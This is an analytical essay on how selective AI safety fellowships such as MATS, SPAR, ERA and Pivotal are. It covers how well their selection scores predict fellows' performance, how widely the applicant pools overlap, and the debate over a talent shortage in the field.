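MATS ran applications through Pangram, a tool that estimates how much of a text an AI system wrote. Mentors were slightly less likely to rank applicants with more AI-written text. If we picked one ranked and one unranked applicant at random, the unranked one would have more AI-written text about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no relationship.

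Heavy users of AI also got lower scores in the second stage. According to the analysis, this suggests that reviewers were marking such text down, intentionally or not. That is possible, but weaker applicants may also rely on AI more, and a language model had done most of the scoring. The result also doesn't show how many of the 2,203 people would not have applied without AI's help.

The analysis recommended a more explicit policy on AI use. MATS's rules for autumn 2026 bar applicants from using language models to write any part of an application unless a particular test allows it. MATS may disqualify applicants who break this rule.

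### What limits the number of places

MATS had enough willing mentors to take more fellows than it did. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors and expected to take a total of 223 fellows (then called scholars). MATS planned to accept about 80 fellows.

MATS chose mentors with the help of 12 advisers, who rated the candidates out of ten. It generally accepted candidates who averaged seven or more, and took some who scored between five and seven to broaden the range of research. It set these cut-offs partly according to how many scholars it wanted, so the advisers did not necessarily think a rejected candidate was poor.

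Mentors have faced more competition too. MATS accepted every prospective mentor in summer 2022, half of them in summer 2025 (57 of 115) and 27% for winter 2026. The number of mentors has still grown faster than the number of fellows. There were 4.4 fellows for each mentor in summer 2022, 1.7 in summer 2025 and 1.2 in summer 2026. This is partly because some mentors now supervise projects together, but the 87 people who applied to mentor in winter 2024–25 wanted an average of 2.6 fellows each.

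In a survey of the winter 2023–24 mentors, 95% said that another scholar would have taken time from their own projects. MATS described mentor time as its limiting constraint in that round, and said it would rather reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one. It also said it lacked the money to admit as many scholars as its mentors wanted. Cutting the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour made room for about 18 more people, in a round of 63.

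MATS could probably still add places if it had more money. It offers each winter 2027 fellow a stipend of $19,200 and $24,000 for computing. At those rates, taking all 63 people on the summer 2026 waiting list would have cost about $2.7 million, before housing, travel and staff. Each six-month extension would have added about $46,000 in stipend. These sums are small compared with the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient Giving, a major funder of MATS, planned to allocate in 2026 to AI safety and catastrophic biological risks. If Coefficient Giving did not fund those places, it may have thought the money would do more good elsewhere, or MATS may not have been able to handle a larger group.

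Staff could well be the tighter limit. MATS's research managers meet most fellows and mentors every week, and other staff run the housing and offices. MATS has not published how many fellows its staff could support. When it announced the autumn round, MATS (2026) described the move to three rounds a year as a way to expand capacity. Spreading fellows over more of the year would help if staff and buildings were full in summer.

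A shortage of acceptable applicants is the least likely explanation. The waiting list is evidence against it, and so is a statement Kidd made when the acceptance rate was about 15%. He said that many rejected applicants were very proficient researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety, who could find nothing better to do. Kidd has an interest in saying so, because MATS raises money to train such people. But mentors ranked applicants for summer 2026 to choose their own fellows, and they ranked one and a half times as many people as MATS could take.

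MATS nevertheless calls AI risk one of the world's most "talent-constrained" problems. This is consistent with turning away good applicants if the field is short of people already trained to do the research. In that case, some of the 63 people on the waiting list could have helped fill the gap, but only after someone paid to train them.

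## Whether MATS's selection predicts performance

MATS made no offer to 94% of its summer 2026 applicants. If its selection is good at identifying people who would do good research, most of those rejected were weaker than the fellows, but they were about as good if selection is close to a lottery.

Some of the May 2026 analyses compare applicants' scores with mentors' choices, and others compare applications with how fellows performed once they arrived.

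### The score and the mentors' choices

The weighted score that decided who reached the mentors in the empirical track, which MATS calls the composite, runs from 0 to 4.

A common measure of how well a score predicts a yes-or-no outcome is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". Here, it is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant whom mentors ranked has a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom they didn't. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. For example, mentors might rank two applicants, who scored 3.5 and 2.5, and pass over three, who scored 3, 2 and 1. The ranked applicant has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a ranked and an unranked applicant, so the AUC is 0.83.

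MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports an AUC of 0.82 for all 1,683 people who chose the empirical track, but only 0.68 for the 791 who reached the mentors. The first figure is higher partly because MATS used the score to screen applicants. Of the 1,536 people whom no mentor ranked, 892 didn't reach the mentors, mostly because their scores were low. Ranked applicants outscored those 892 in about 93% of pairs, which mostly reflects MATS's own cut-off. The 0.68 is the better test of the score because mentors could have ranked anyone in that group.

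The score still predicted something at that stage. The counts below follow from the percentages MATS gives for each fifth of the pool.

| Fifth of applicants, by score | Reached the mentors | Ranked | Ranked, as a share of those who reached the mentors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 55 of 336 | 3 | 5% |
| Second | 100 of 337 | 9 | 9% |
| Third | 105 of 337 | 10 | 10% |
| Fourth | 194 of 335 | 28 | 14% |
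| Highest | 337 of 338 | 97 | 29% |

Mentors were about five times as likely to rank someone from the top fifth as someone from the bottom fifth, but they left seven in ten of the top fifth unranked.

Weighting research, technical and soft skills differently would not have helped much. When MATS let a statistical model choose the weights, the AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.71 on the applicants it tested, a difference that could easily be chance. One reason may be that a single score has to compromise between mentors who want different things. According to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, mentors in streams that study the inner workings of AI models put a lot of weight on mathematics, while those in streams on controlling and overseeing AI systems cared more about software engineering and soft skills.

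All of this evidence concerns which applicants mentors wanted before the applicants had done any work. Mentors' preferences could match the scores even if neither predicted performance.

### How fellows did after admission

Mentors rate their fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. In May 2026, the summer round had just begun and had no ratings, so nobody could check the composite against them. MATS instead looked at earlier rounds, in which applicants had taken a standard coding test from CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares scores on that test with admission and later ratings.

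| Round | AUC for admission | Fellows with a rating | Correlation with mentors' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
| Summer 2025 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| Winter 2026 | 0.78 | 71 | +0.02 |

Applicants who did well on the coding test were more likely to get into MATS, probably because reviewers could see their results. But mentors rated fellows who had done well on the test no higher than those who had done badly. Each group's correlation between test results and mentor ratings could be off by about 0.25 in either direction, because the groups are small. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always rise together, and 0 that they are unrelated.) Pooling the correlations gives about −0.09, give or take 0.14, so there may be a weak positive relationship among fellows but probably not a strong one.

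Perhaps the rest of the application does better. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines the coding score with education, background and, for the last two rounds, reviewers' marks for things like research independence and past publications. Together these explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in the three rounds, among 57, 67 and 55 fellows. (A summary page gives 37 and 58 for the first two groups.)

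Even those percentages are too high, because a model with several features will always fit a small group partly by luck. If MATS used five features for the first round and nine for the others, as its description suggests, random numbers would have explained about 9%, 14% and 17% on average. The standard correction lowers the percentages to roughly zero, 24% and 12%.

The only round with no predictive power was the one without reviewers' marks, so the reviewers may have noticed something that the coding test and a list of qualifications did not show. Their assessment of an applicant's publication record was the most consistent signal. It also helped predict whether fellows would publish after the programme, which is unsurprising because people who have already published are more likely to publish again.

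MATS has since begun using a language model for much of the reviewers' work. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* tested a simple version of the model's sorting on earlier applicants' résumés. This version explained about 5% of the variation in ratings, compared with about 17% for the winter 2026 reviewers. MATS called the comparison unfair because the simple version left out most of the full process's scoring. The full version has not been tested against ratings.

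In one outside check of the composite, a stream run jointly by Anthropic and OpenAI gave some summer 2026 applicants a five-hour research engineering task, which the companies had designed without reference to MATS's score. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports that among the 87 people who completed the task, the correlation between their composite and task scores was +0.05, with a plausible range from −0.17 to +0.26. The coding test's correlation with the task score was slightly higher, at +0.15, but its range also included zero.

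Mentors' ratings are an imperfect measure of performance. A single factor accounts for between 60% and 70% of the variation in the four marks. MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor who likes a fellow's work tends to give higher marks on everything. A fellow's results also depend on the project and on how well the fellow and mentor get along, which no application could reveal.

Other selective programmes have the same problem. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues studied students on American programmes that train people as both doctors and researchers. They found that no information from the students' applications predicted their performance, even when they compared the top and bottom fifths.

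### Why a useful test can look useless

Everyone in these comparisons had already passed some or all of the selection process. This makes a test look less predictive than it is, a problem called range restriction. Suppose ten applicants have test scores from 1 to 10, and we know how well each would perform as a fellow.

| Test score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
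| Performance | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 7 | 10 | 8 |

Across all ten people, the correlation between test score and performance is 0.90. If the programme admits the four who scored 7 or more, their performances are 9, 7, 10 and 8, and the correlation among them is zero. Someone who studied only the fellows would conclude that the test was worthless, even though it picked out the four best people.

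In less extreme cases, a standard formula gives the size of the effect. Let r be the correlation in the whole pool and u the spread of scores among those admitted, as a fraction of the spread in the pool. If the programme selects on the test alone, then

correlation among those admitted = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

If selection scores had a correlation of 0.4 with performance across the applicant pool, and fellows' scores were half as spread out as the pool's, the correlation among fellows would be 0.21. A study of 70 fellows would be too small to reliably distinguish that from zero.

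The 87 people who took the companies' task had passed both MATS's selection and the stream's own, so most of them had similar composite scores. The near-zero correlation is therefore weak evidence about whether the score would distinguish strong engineers from weak ones in the full pool.

Range restriction is a weaker explanation for the coding test's results. An AUC of 0.70 to 0.78 means that many applicants got in with lower scores than others who didn't, so fellows' scores still varied a good deal.

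In all three rounds, fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower marks for commitment to the mission, with correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14. Selecting on several qualities at once may explain this. Someone who codes badly needs another strength to get in, such as a long-standing interest in AI safety, while an excellent coder may get in without one. The two qualities could then be negatively related among fellows even if they were unrelated among applicants.

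MATS's analysis recommended dropping the coding test or giving it less weight. The evidence supports this when choosing among applicants who are all fairly strong. But few applicants who would struggle became fellows, so the evidence doesn't show that the test fails to identify them.

### The applicants nobody rated

To find out how many good applicants MATS rejects, we would need to see how some rejected applicants perform. The closest available evidence comes from applicants who reached the mentors despite scoring too low for the usual route. MATS let them through for other reasons, so they are not a random sample of low-scoring applicants.

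Fourteen applicants got through because they scored in the top tenth on the coding test, and mentors ranked five of them. But their average composite score was 2.55, slightly above the average for everyone who reached the mentors, so they were not weak applicants. Another 14 had trained with Neel Nanda, a mentor who runs his own selection process. Mentors ranked eight of them, about the same share as among his trainees who had passed the gate. That suggests the gate would have excluded some good applicants, unless Nanda was mostly choosing people he already knew.

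The largest group was 118 people a language model had recommended for particular streams. Mentors ranked 13 of them (11%), compared with 19% of everyone they saw in the empirical track.

If mentors had ranked the 892 people they never saw at the same rate as others in the same fifth of the table, they would have ranked roughly 80 of them. This is probably too high, since the applicants who did reach mentors had something else in their favour and mentors have few places to fill. Even a quarter of that would be 20 people, in a round that made 126 offers.

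Random admission would give a better estimate. Suppose MATS drew lots among 100 applicants near the cut-off and admitted 50 of them. If those 50 did as well as fellows with much higher scores, the score would predict performance poorly in that range, and many of the people just below the cut-off could probably have done the work too. If they did clearly worse, MATS would have good evidence that its selection works. MATS could also compare the 50 it admitted with the 50 who lost the draw to estimate how much the fellowship itself changes people's careers.

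*Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), by evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters, looked at 17 AI safety training programmes and found that none had published a follow-up of rejected applicants or any other comparison group. She proposed comparing applicants just above the cut-off with those just below it, which would not require a lottery. Programmes already hold applicants' scores, and public profiles show who later works in AI safety.

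A commenter with a background in global health went further and suggested that MATS randomise one round among its best applicants. Kidd took this as a way to test selection and thought it would have little value. Kidd argued that advanced AI might be only a few years away, so every round counted, and that the most important results of a fellowship take another 6 to 18 months to appear. Mentors are also unpaid volunteers who choose their own fellows, and Kidd thought the best mentors would want to work only with the strongest applicants.

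The commenter replied that the trial was meant to measure the effect of the fellowship, not the selection. Thomas-Walters pointed out that her design would not require a mentor to take anyone they hadn't chosen. Kidd also set out the case for a trial, saying that MATS might be doing harm by choosing fellows badly, and that a panel of experts could judge the fellows' research at the end of the programme, which would avoid waiting years for results.

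The objection about mentors is strong against a lottery open to all applicants, but weaker against one limited to applicants whom mentors have ranked. In summer 2026, MATS could have accepted 80 of the 189 ranked applicants outright and drawn lots among the other 109 for the remaining 46 places. Some mentors would have lost a first choice, but none would have had to take someone they had turned down. The earlier screening stage would be even easier to test. MATS could send mentors a few dozen randomly chosen applicants from just below the cut-off, without identifying them as such, and count how many the mentors ranked.

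Some commenters thought a lottery would be unfair to a top-ranked applicant who lost. Another replied that the order of the best applicants is mostly noise, so a lottery announced in advance might be fairer than pretending to know the order. Thomas-Walters made a similar point, citing one senior researcher's early and later ratings of 60 junior researchers. The two who turned out best had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

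Small sample sizes are a more serious problem. MATS says that 75% of its earlier alumni work in AI safety or security. If 50% of the people who lost the draw did too, a study would need about 55 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 65% did, it would need about 325 in each group. Thomas-Walters therefore suggested pooling several programmes.

Someone who had worked with ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps, said that a study of applicants near the cut-off would not measure the programme's effect on the best participants. In their experience the 15th and 16th applicants are much alike, but the programme exists mainly for the best three, who may achieve more than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters, answering a similar point from another commenter, argued that the most impressive applicants were also the most likely to have found their way into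 the field without help.

### Did the fellows get better?

In the comments on Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), people disagreed about whether fellows had got better as the acceptance rate fell. Kidd said that measures of technical ability, such as mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores, had consistently risen.

One critic thought it obvious that the median fellow had been getting worse for several rounds, and suspected that applicants were getting better at looking suitable. The critic wrote that half the fellows could not really explain why AI might be an existential risk by the end of the programme. In the critic's view, fellows might have become better at machine learning, but they were worse contributors to the field.

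There is a little evidence that some applicants game the selection process. MATS identified some people who had cheated on a test of research judgement in summer 2026. They got high scores, but mentors rarely ranked them, so the later stages mostly filtered them out, at least in this case.

A fellow who had attended both the fourth round and the eighth, in summer 2025, thought quality had slipped slightly, though the fourth had more very incompetent people as well as more very impressive ones. The fellow had met some people in 2025 who seemed never to have thought about existential risk, but believed most were very concerned about it. Another commenter offered an explanation other than gaming, which was that the first rounds drew on people who had cared about AI safety for years, and MATS had to recruit newcomers once those people had taken part.

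Coding scores are poor evidence for Kidd's side because they had no clear relationship with mentors' ratings of fellows. Those ratings are more relevant, and MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports them for four rounds.

| Round | Ratings | Average out of 10 | Share rated 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 95 | 7.20 | 22% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 76 | 7.34 | 33% |
| Summer 2025 | 106 | 7.16 | 25% |
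| Winter 2026 | 93 | 7.52 | 40% |

The average did not rise steadily over the first three rounds, the only ones of these that had finished when Kidd wrote. Kidd may have had earlier rounds in mind, or only the technical marks. The higher average for winter 2026 is less likely to be due to chance, but MATS had not calculated an overall rating for that round, so the analysis uses one constructed from the four separate marks.

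Mentors rated fellows slightly higher in winter 2024–25 than in summer 2025, even though the summer round's acceptance rate appears to have been lower. MATS planned about 80 places for the winter round, which would be 9% of that round's completed applications, compared with 6.7% in summer.

The table doesn't support the critic either, since average ratings did not fall as the programme grew. But the ratings start in 2024, too late to include the early fellows whom the critic remembered, and the mentors changed from round to round. If newer mentors care more about machine learning than about the reasons for worrying about AI, they could be just as pleased with fellows whom the critic would consider worse. Kidd agreed that more mentors now look mainly for the ability to carry out research, and thought this was a good thing.

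Part of the disagreement is therefore about what makes a good fellow, which ratings can't settle. The critic's factual claim would be easier to check, because mentors rate knowledge of AI safety separately and MATS could publish the average rating for each round.

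## SPAR, Pivotal and other AI safety fellowships

MATS has published far more about its applicants than other AI safety fellowships. Most others give one approximate percentage or none, and some quoted rates are secondhand reports from applicants. SPAR, which is part-time, remote and unpaid, seems to accept nearly one applicant in five. Recent figures for full-time, paid programmes are mostly between 1% and 6%.

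### Where the figures come from

The fullest account outside MATS is from ERA, the Existential Risk Alliance, which described how it chose fellows for its summer 2023 research programme. It interviewed 80 people and accepted 31 (39%). People could apply in more than one subject, and 556 people submitted 631 applications, so 5.6% of applicants got a place. ERA gives the figure as 5% of applicants, but that is the share of applications. Fewer than half of the applications were for AI, and the rest were for subjects such as climate change, biosecurity and nuclear risk.

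ERA planned for about 20 fellows but accepted 31 of its 556 applicants (5.6%) because so many applications were excellent. It made room by letting some fellows work remotely. If it had kept to 20, it would have accepted 3.6%. The 11 extra fellows are better evidence of a surplus of strong applicants than either percentage, because ERA wanted more people than it had planned places for. There may also have been strong applicants among those it never interviewed, since the interviews changed its ranking of candidates considerably.

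*On failing to get EA jobs*, a pseudonymous post by Ávila, gives several other figures second-hand, from what applicants were hearing by mid-2024. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group that takes interns, reportedly said "out of 600, we can only take 20", which is 3.3%. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) told people that only 3% of applicants had got as far as they had, so its final acceptance rate can't have been higher than that. Someone from GovAI, which studies how to govern AI, said it was so competitive that applying was probably not worthwhile.

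yeedrag, whose MATS application took 22 hours, heard that SPAR had accepted about 18% in autumn 2025 and that ERA had made offers to about 1% in its winter 2026 round. The SPAR figure is plausible. It lies between the rates SPAR has published for people who sent few and many applications, and SPAR planned to accept over 200 people that autumn, which would imply about 1,100 applicants. There is less support for the ERA figure. yeedrag also heard that about 20% of applicants reached ERA's second stage, and ERA's *About the Fellowship* gives the same share for a later round, but ERA has not confirmed the 1%.

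| Round | What the rate counts | Accepted | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERA, summer 2023 | 631 applications | 31 | 4.9% | ERA |
| ERA, summer 2023 | 556 people | 31 | 5.6% | ERA |
| CHAI internship, by mid-2024 | about 600 applicants | 20 | 3.3% | Applicant's report (Ávila) |
| SPAR, autumn 2025 | all applicants | over 200 planned | about 18% | Applicant's report (yeedrag) |
| Pivotal, round closing in November 2025 | applicants, number not given | not given | about 3.5% | Pivotal's estimate |
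| ERA, winter 2026 | applicants, number not given | not given | about 1% | Applicant's report (yeedrag) |
| Pivotal, typical rate as of 2026 | applicants, number not given | about 25 a round | about 3% | Pivotal |

Other well-known programmes publicise their fellows' career outcomes but don't appear to publish how many people apply. Anthropic says over 40% of its past fellows received a full-time offer from the company. According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, over 80% of the first group of Astra fellows now work full-time in AI safety, and LASR Labs says 90% of its alumni went on to work in AI safety or security. These figures help explain why people apply, but they don't measure how selective the programmes are.

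In 2026, the Lateral Workshop, a three-day event for experienced professionals moving into AI safety, received over 700 applications for its first round. Jacob, one of the organisers, wrote that it had turned away some top candidates for lack of room. But it had also interviewed nearly everyone who could clearly explain the field's priorities, and most of the applications that fell short came from people who had not yet absorbed them. The workshop therefore had more strong applicants than places, but the surplus was much smaller than the 700 applications would suggest. Pivotal pays $1,000 to anyone who recommends a person it then accepts, which suggests it doesn't think all the best people are already applying.

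### Applying to more projects

SPAR's autumn 2025 figures show that people who applied to more projects were more likely to get a place, and they come with advice to apply to many. The figures are weaker evidence for this advice than they seem, because applicants chose how many projects to apply to.

The last column of the table gives the share of strong applicants in each group that would produce SPAR's rates exactly if strong applicants got in 40% of the time and the rest 10% of the time, however many projects they applied to. The third column is based on the opposite assumption, that applicants are all alike and each application has an independent 9% chance of success.

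| Projects applied to | SPAR's acceptance rate | Rate if each application had a 9% chance | Strong applicants needed to explain SPAR's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 13% | 13% | 10% |
| 3–5 | 20% | 31% | 33% |
| 6–10 | 33% | 53% | 77% |

So the whole pattern could arise because stronger or keener people apply more widely. Alternatively, extra applications could help, but by less than they would if each had an independent chance of success, perhaps because people apply to the best-suited project first or because applicants with weak CVs are rejected everywhere.

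Applying to more projects almost certainly helps somewhat, since nobody gets onto a project without applying to it. SPAR could measure how much it helps by encouraging a random half of the people who had applied to two projects to apply to three more, then comparing the two halves' results.

MATS has similar data, which include a score for applicants' quality. *Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* reports that mentors ranked 5.5% of people who applied to one or two streams and 18.7% of those who applied to three to five, although the two groups had almost the same average score (1.29 and 1.37). People who applied to six to ten scored much higher on average (2.07), but mentors ranked only 17.5% of them. The analysis concludes that the number of streams itself matters little, but its statistical model gives that number more weight than the score (0.28 against 0.19,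 on a common scale).

The conclusion may still be right, since the score was designed for the empirical track and may be a poor measure of policy applicants. But on these numbers, applying to three streams instead of one looks worthwhile, and there is little evidence that applying to eight is better than applying to four.

Applying to more projects can raise one person's chance of getting a place, but if all of SPAR's applicants doubled their applications and the number of places stayed the same, the average person's chance would not change, and mentors would have twice as much to read. The extra applications would raise the average chance only if some projects had too few suitable applicants to fill their places. SPAR marks projects that have drawn fewer applications, which should steer some people towards them.

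### Pivotal's expected-value calculation

Pivotal runs a nine-week fellowship in London. It worried that its low acceptance rate would put off promising people, and in late 2025 it published a calculator to help them decide whether to apply. Pivotal's *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* treats an application as a bet:

expected value = P × (F + I − A) + V − T

P is the applicant's chance of getting in. F is the stipend plus about £1,500 in travel, accommodation and meals, and I is everything else the applicant would gain, such as contacts, mentoring and the good their work might do. A is what they would otherwise earn or achieve during the fellowship. V is the value of what they learn from applying, which Pivotal sets at £10, and T is the cost of the time spent on the application.

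Pivotal describes two hypothetical applicants, an undergraduate with a 2% chance of acceptance and an early-career professional with a 10% chance. The table uses the values from these examples but replaces both chances with the 3.5% average.

| | Undergraduate | Professional |
|---|---|---|
| Stipend and expenses (F) | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Other benefits (I) | £8,000 | £10,000 |
| Value of the alternative (A) | £3,000 | £16,000 |
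| Net gain from a place | £12,500 | £1,500 |
| Cost of applying (T) | £80 (4 hours at £20) | £180 (3 hours at £60) |
| Expected value at 3.5% | +£367.50 | −£117.50 |
| Chance needed to break even | 0.6% | 11.3% |

For the undergraduate, 3.5% of £12,500 is £437.50. Adding £10 and subtracting £80 leaves £367.50, so applying is clearly worthwhile, and would be even without the £8,000 of other benefits.

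Applying is not worthwhile for the professional at a 3.5% acceptance rate, and at Pivotal's 10% it still has an expected loss of £20. Cutting the application to two hours turns that loss into a gain of £40. If the professional values the other benefits at £20,000 instead of £10,000, applying is worth £232.50 even at 3.5%. For people who already have a good job, the decision therefore depends mainly on the value of these other benefits, which they have to guess.

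Pivotal suggests including the altruistic value of the work in that number, possibly tens of thousands of pounds. This overstates the value of a place if another good applicant would otherwise take it, because only the difference between the two people's work then counts. SPAR says that the difference between accepted and rejected candidates can be small. Counting only this difference would not change the undergraduate's decision, but it matters for the field as a whole. If 1,000 people each spend two to four hours competing for 35 places, they spend between 57 and 114 hours per place. An extra application benefits the field only if it improves the choice of fellows.

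### Linked outcomes and the cost of rejection

A commenter who had felt put off by low acceptance rates thought the case against applying was stronger than Pivotal allowed. They argued that many applicants already send as many applications as they have energy for, so an application to Pivotal replaces one to somewhere else. Pivotal replied that people can include this in the value they put on their time. It thought what they would do during the fellowship mattered much more, since the fellowship takes over 100 times as many hours as the application.

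The commenter also suspected that a minority of applicants have a good chance and most have almost none. If so, the acceptance rate can be far from every applicant's own chance. For example, if 1,000 people apply for 35 places, the acceptance rate is 3.5%. If 100 of them have a 30% chance each, they will take about 30 of the places, and the other 900 will have a chance of about 0.6% each.

This matters even more to someone applying to several programmes, because the same people may be strong candidates at all of them. If everyone had an independent 3.5% chance at each programme, 30% of people would get at least one offer from ten applications. If every programme favoured the same 100 people, 97% of those 100 and 5% of everyone else would get at least one offer, which is 15% of the whole pool. Someone from this second pool who had been rejected ten times would have about a 0.7% chance at the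 next programme.

Pivotal did not answer this point directly. Its post had already said that applicants are not random draws from the pool and advised them to compare themselves with past fellows. That comparison helps people who resemble past fellows, but others will find it hard to rule themselves out because Pivotal has admitted everyone from first-semester undergraduates to engineers with decades of experience.

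Individual cases suggest that an applicant's results at different fellowships are loosely correlated. yeedrag got offers from both SPAR and ERA. At the rates yeedrag heard, an applicant with average, independent chances would get both about once in 550 attempts. Someone who replied to *I am unable to get any AI safety related fellowships* advises large technology organisations on AI safety and had applied unsuccessfully for every advertised fellowship for at least five years. Applicants may be rejected repeatedly for reasons other than lack of ability. ERA turned down several people in 2023 because it considered them overqualified, and other programmes for newcomers may well do the same.

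But yeedrag also failed to get into MATS and then got into Astra, which reused the same coding score and references. A rejection from one programme is therefore only a rough guide to another's decision.

The commenter's last objection was that sending out many applications with little chance of success is demoralising. Pivotal agreed, and said that people could include this in the hourly value of their time. For example, an unemployed person who hated applying might value their time at £200 an hour. At that rate, the undergraduate's four hours would cost £800, and the expected value at 3.5% would fall from a gain of £367.50 to a loss of £352.50. Pivotal's reply therefore implies that some people with plenty of free time shouldn't apply.

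An hourly rate is also an odd way to measure the distress of rejection, which may be just as bad after a short form as after a long one. Subtracting a fixed amount for each rejection would be simpler. The undergraduate's gain would disappear if a rejection felt as bad as losing about £380.

Useful feedback would partly make up for this, but programmes vary a lot in how much they give. ERA gave feedback to 19 of the 23 people who asked for it in 2023. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026), based on letters from more than 20 organisations, found that a few organisations sent only short, generic letters, while MATS gave one third-stage applicant long comments on their work test. ML4Good, which runs training camps, had seven versions of its letter for different kinds of applicant.

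### How far the applicant pools overlap

yeedrag applied to seven programmes. The hours below add up the stages that yeedrag lists for each, counting the coding test shared by MATS and Astra only once.

| Programme | Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 22 | No offer |
| Astra | 15.5 | Offer, accepted |
| SPAR | 9 | Offer |
| LASR Labs | 4 | Declined the final interview |
| ERA | 3.5 | Offer |
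| CHAI | 3 | No decision yet |
| MARS, a part-remote mentoring programme | 3 | Rejected in the second round |

That is 60 hours, or about nine per programme, compared with about 15 per application for EA applicant in 2019. More time did not mean more success, since the longest application failed and one of the shortest led to an offer. SPAR initially rejected yeedrag by mistake and corrected the error after two mentors asked what had happened.

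Applicants may also spend longer than programmes expect. ERA asked people to spend no more than two hours on its 2023 form, but the 17 fellows who answered a survey had spent 6.8 hours on average, ranging from one to 20. As successful applicants, they may have taken more care than most.

Ávila's list of rejections includes eight fellowships and internships in AI safety or related fields, two of them connected with ERA. Ávila later reported about nine more rejections and three acceptances. Ávila and yeedrag together account for 15 entries in programmes' application totals. Seven programmes with 1,000 applicants each would be choosing from only 1,000 people if everyone applied as widely as yeedrag, and from 7,000 if nobody applied to more than one. The real number is somewhere in between, and people who write about their applications have probably sent more than most applicants.

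No programme appears to have published how many of its applicants also applied elsewhere. The closest evidence covers people who got in. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* looked at 647 alumni of nine programmes and found that 139 (21.5%) had done another fellowship. The share was 21% for MATS, 25% for Pivotal and 30% for ERA.

The overlap among applicants is probably much larger, because most people who apply to two selective programmes don't get into both. We can't estimate how much larger from the alumni figures, because some people did their fellowships years apart, and the first may have helped them get the second. Of the 84 ERA alumni, 17 did another fellowship afterwards and eight had done one before, which suggests that people often use ERA as a step towards other programmes.

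MATS and Constellation, which runs Astra, already share some applicants' references and test scores, so they could probably count the people who apply to both fairly easily. ERA forwarded some of its 2023 candidates to MATS and two other programmes. According to *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, somebody is building a shared database of applicants, but it is not yet public.

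Because of this overlap, several programmes may also assess the same person from scratch. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* proposes that fellowships write letters of recommendation for promising people they reject, so that others can spend less time reviewing them. This would save work, but it would also make programmes' decisions less independent of each other. Ávila was happy for organisations to share a résumé but not their evaluations, fearing that one failure would affect every later application.

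### Have places kept up with applications?

In its reply to the commenter, Pivotal also made a rough guess that acceptance rates across AI safety programmes had stayed largely constant for about two years, because the number of places had grown with interest. Pivotal itself grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. If its acceptance rate was 3.5% in both years, it received about 430 applications in 2024 and 1,090 in 2025, but it has not published either total.

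Several programmes did add places. SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026, up from just over 80 the previous autumn. Horizon, which places fellows in the US government, said in a job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate*, that its cohorts had more than doubled since it began, to 35 new fellows in 2026, and that staff capacity was the main obstacle to growing further. ARENA, a short course in machine learning for AI safety, stayed about the same size, with 28 participants in its fifth round, 27 in its sixth and 29 in its seventh, in early 2026.

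The acceptance rates fit Pivotal's guess less well. MATS accepted 15% of applicants in winter 2023–24 and less than 7% in summer 2025, so its rate more than halved in the period Pivotal was describing, although it seems to have levelled off since. ERA's rate fell from about 5% in 2023 to about 1% in winter 2026, if yeedrag heard correctly, but in between ERA narrowed from several subjects to AI alone. SPAR has no earlier rate to compare with the 18%. The guess may be right for Pivotal, but it is probably wrong for the field, since MATS is the largest full-time programme.

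Pivotal also thought its best fellows had become more exceptional while the standard for admission had stayed about the same. A constant acceptance rate would not confirm this, because newer applicants may have been stronger or weaker than earlier ones.

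## The dispute over a talent shortage, 2024 to 2026

In 2019, people in effective altruism argued about how employers could reject so many good applicants and still report a talent shortage. By 2025, application numbers had grown, and some applicants no longer believed in the shortage. Siobhan Ball, who wrote *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?* that year, said that most of the roughly 25 roles she had applied for had drawn 300 to 400 applicants, including some roles at small and newly founded organisations.

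Ball concluded that the movement had far more capable people than jobs. If so, employers could save money by hiring through their professional networks or from shared lists of candidates, instead of spending months on open recruitment. She also warned that constant appeals to take up a high-impact career could start to look like a pyramid scheme if the movement could not employ the people it attracted.

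In her view, an employer can't call itself talent-constrained if many of its applicants could do the job competently. Several people who replied thought that the best candidate was often worth much more than a merely competent one, so an employer could have hundreds of competent applicants and still lack the person it wanted.

### The 1,200 applications and the 715 jobs

Ball's most striking figure was the more than 1,200 applicants for a role at Open Philanthropy. The commenter who dismissed over 800 of those applications as nonsense blamed people who paste the same text into every form or use websites that fill in forms for them. They added that the number might be "over 10000", presumably meaning 1,000, and did not explain how they knew. If they were right, the role had roughly 200 to 400 serious applicants, which Ball still thought was plenty.

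Bella, who works at 80,000 Hours, doubted that such numbers were typical. The five hiring rounds Bella had run there drew 91 to 137 applicants each, and Bella believed the organisation's record was around 500, for a recent adviser role. The 80,000 Hours job board listed 715 jobs at the time, and Bella was sure many of them got few or no applications from readers of the movement's forum.

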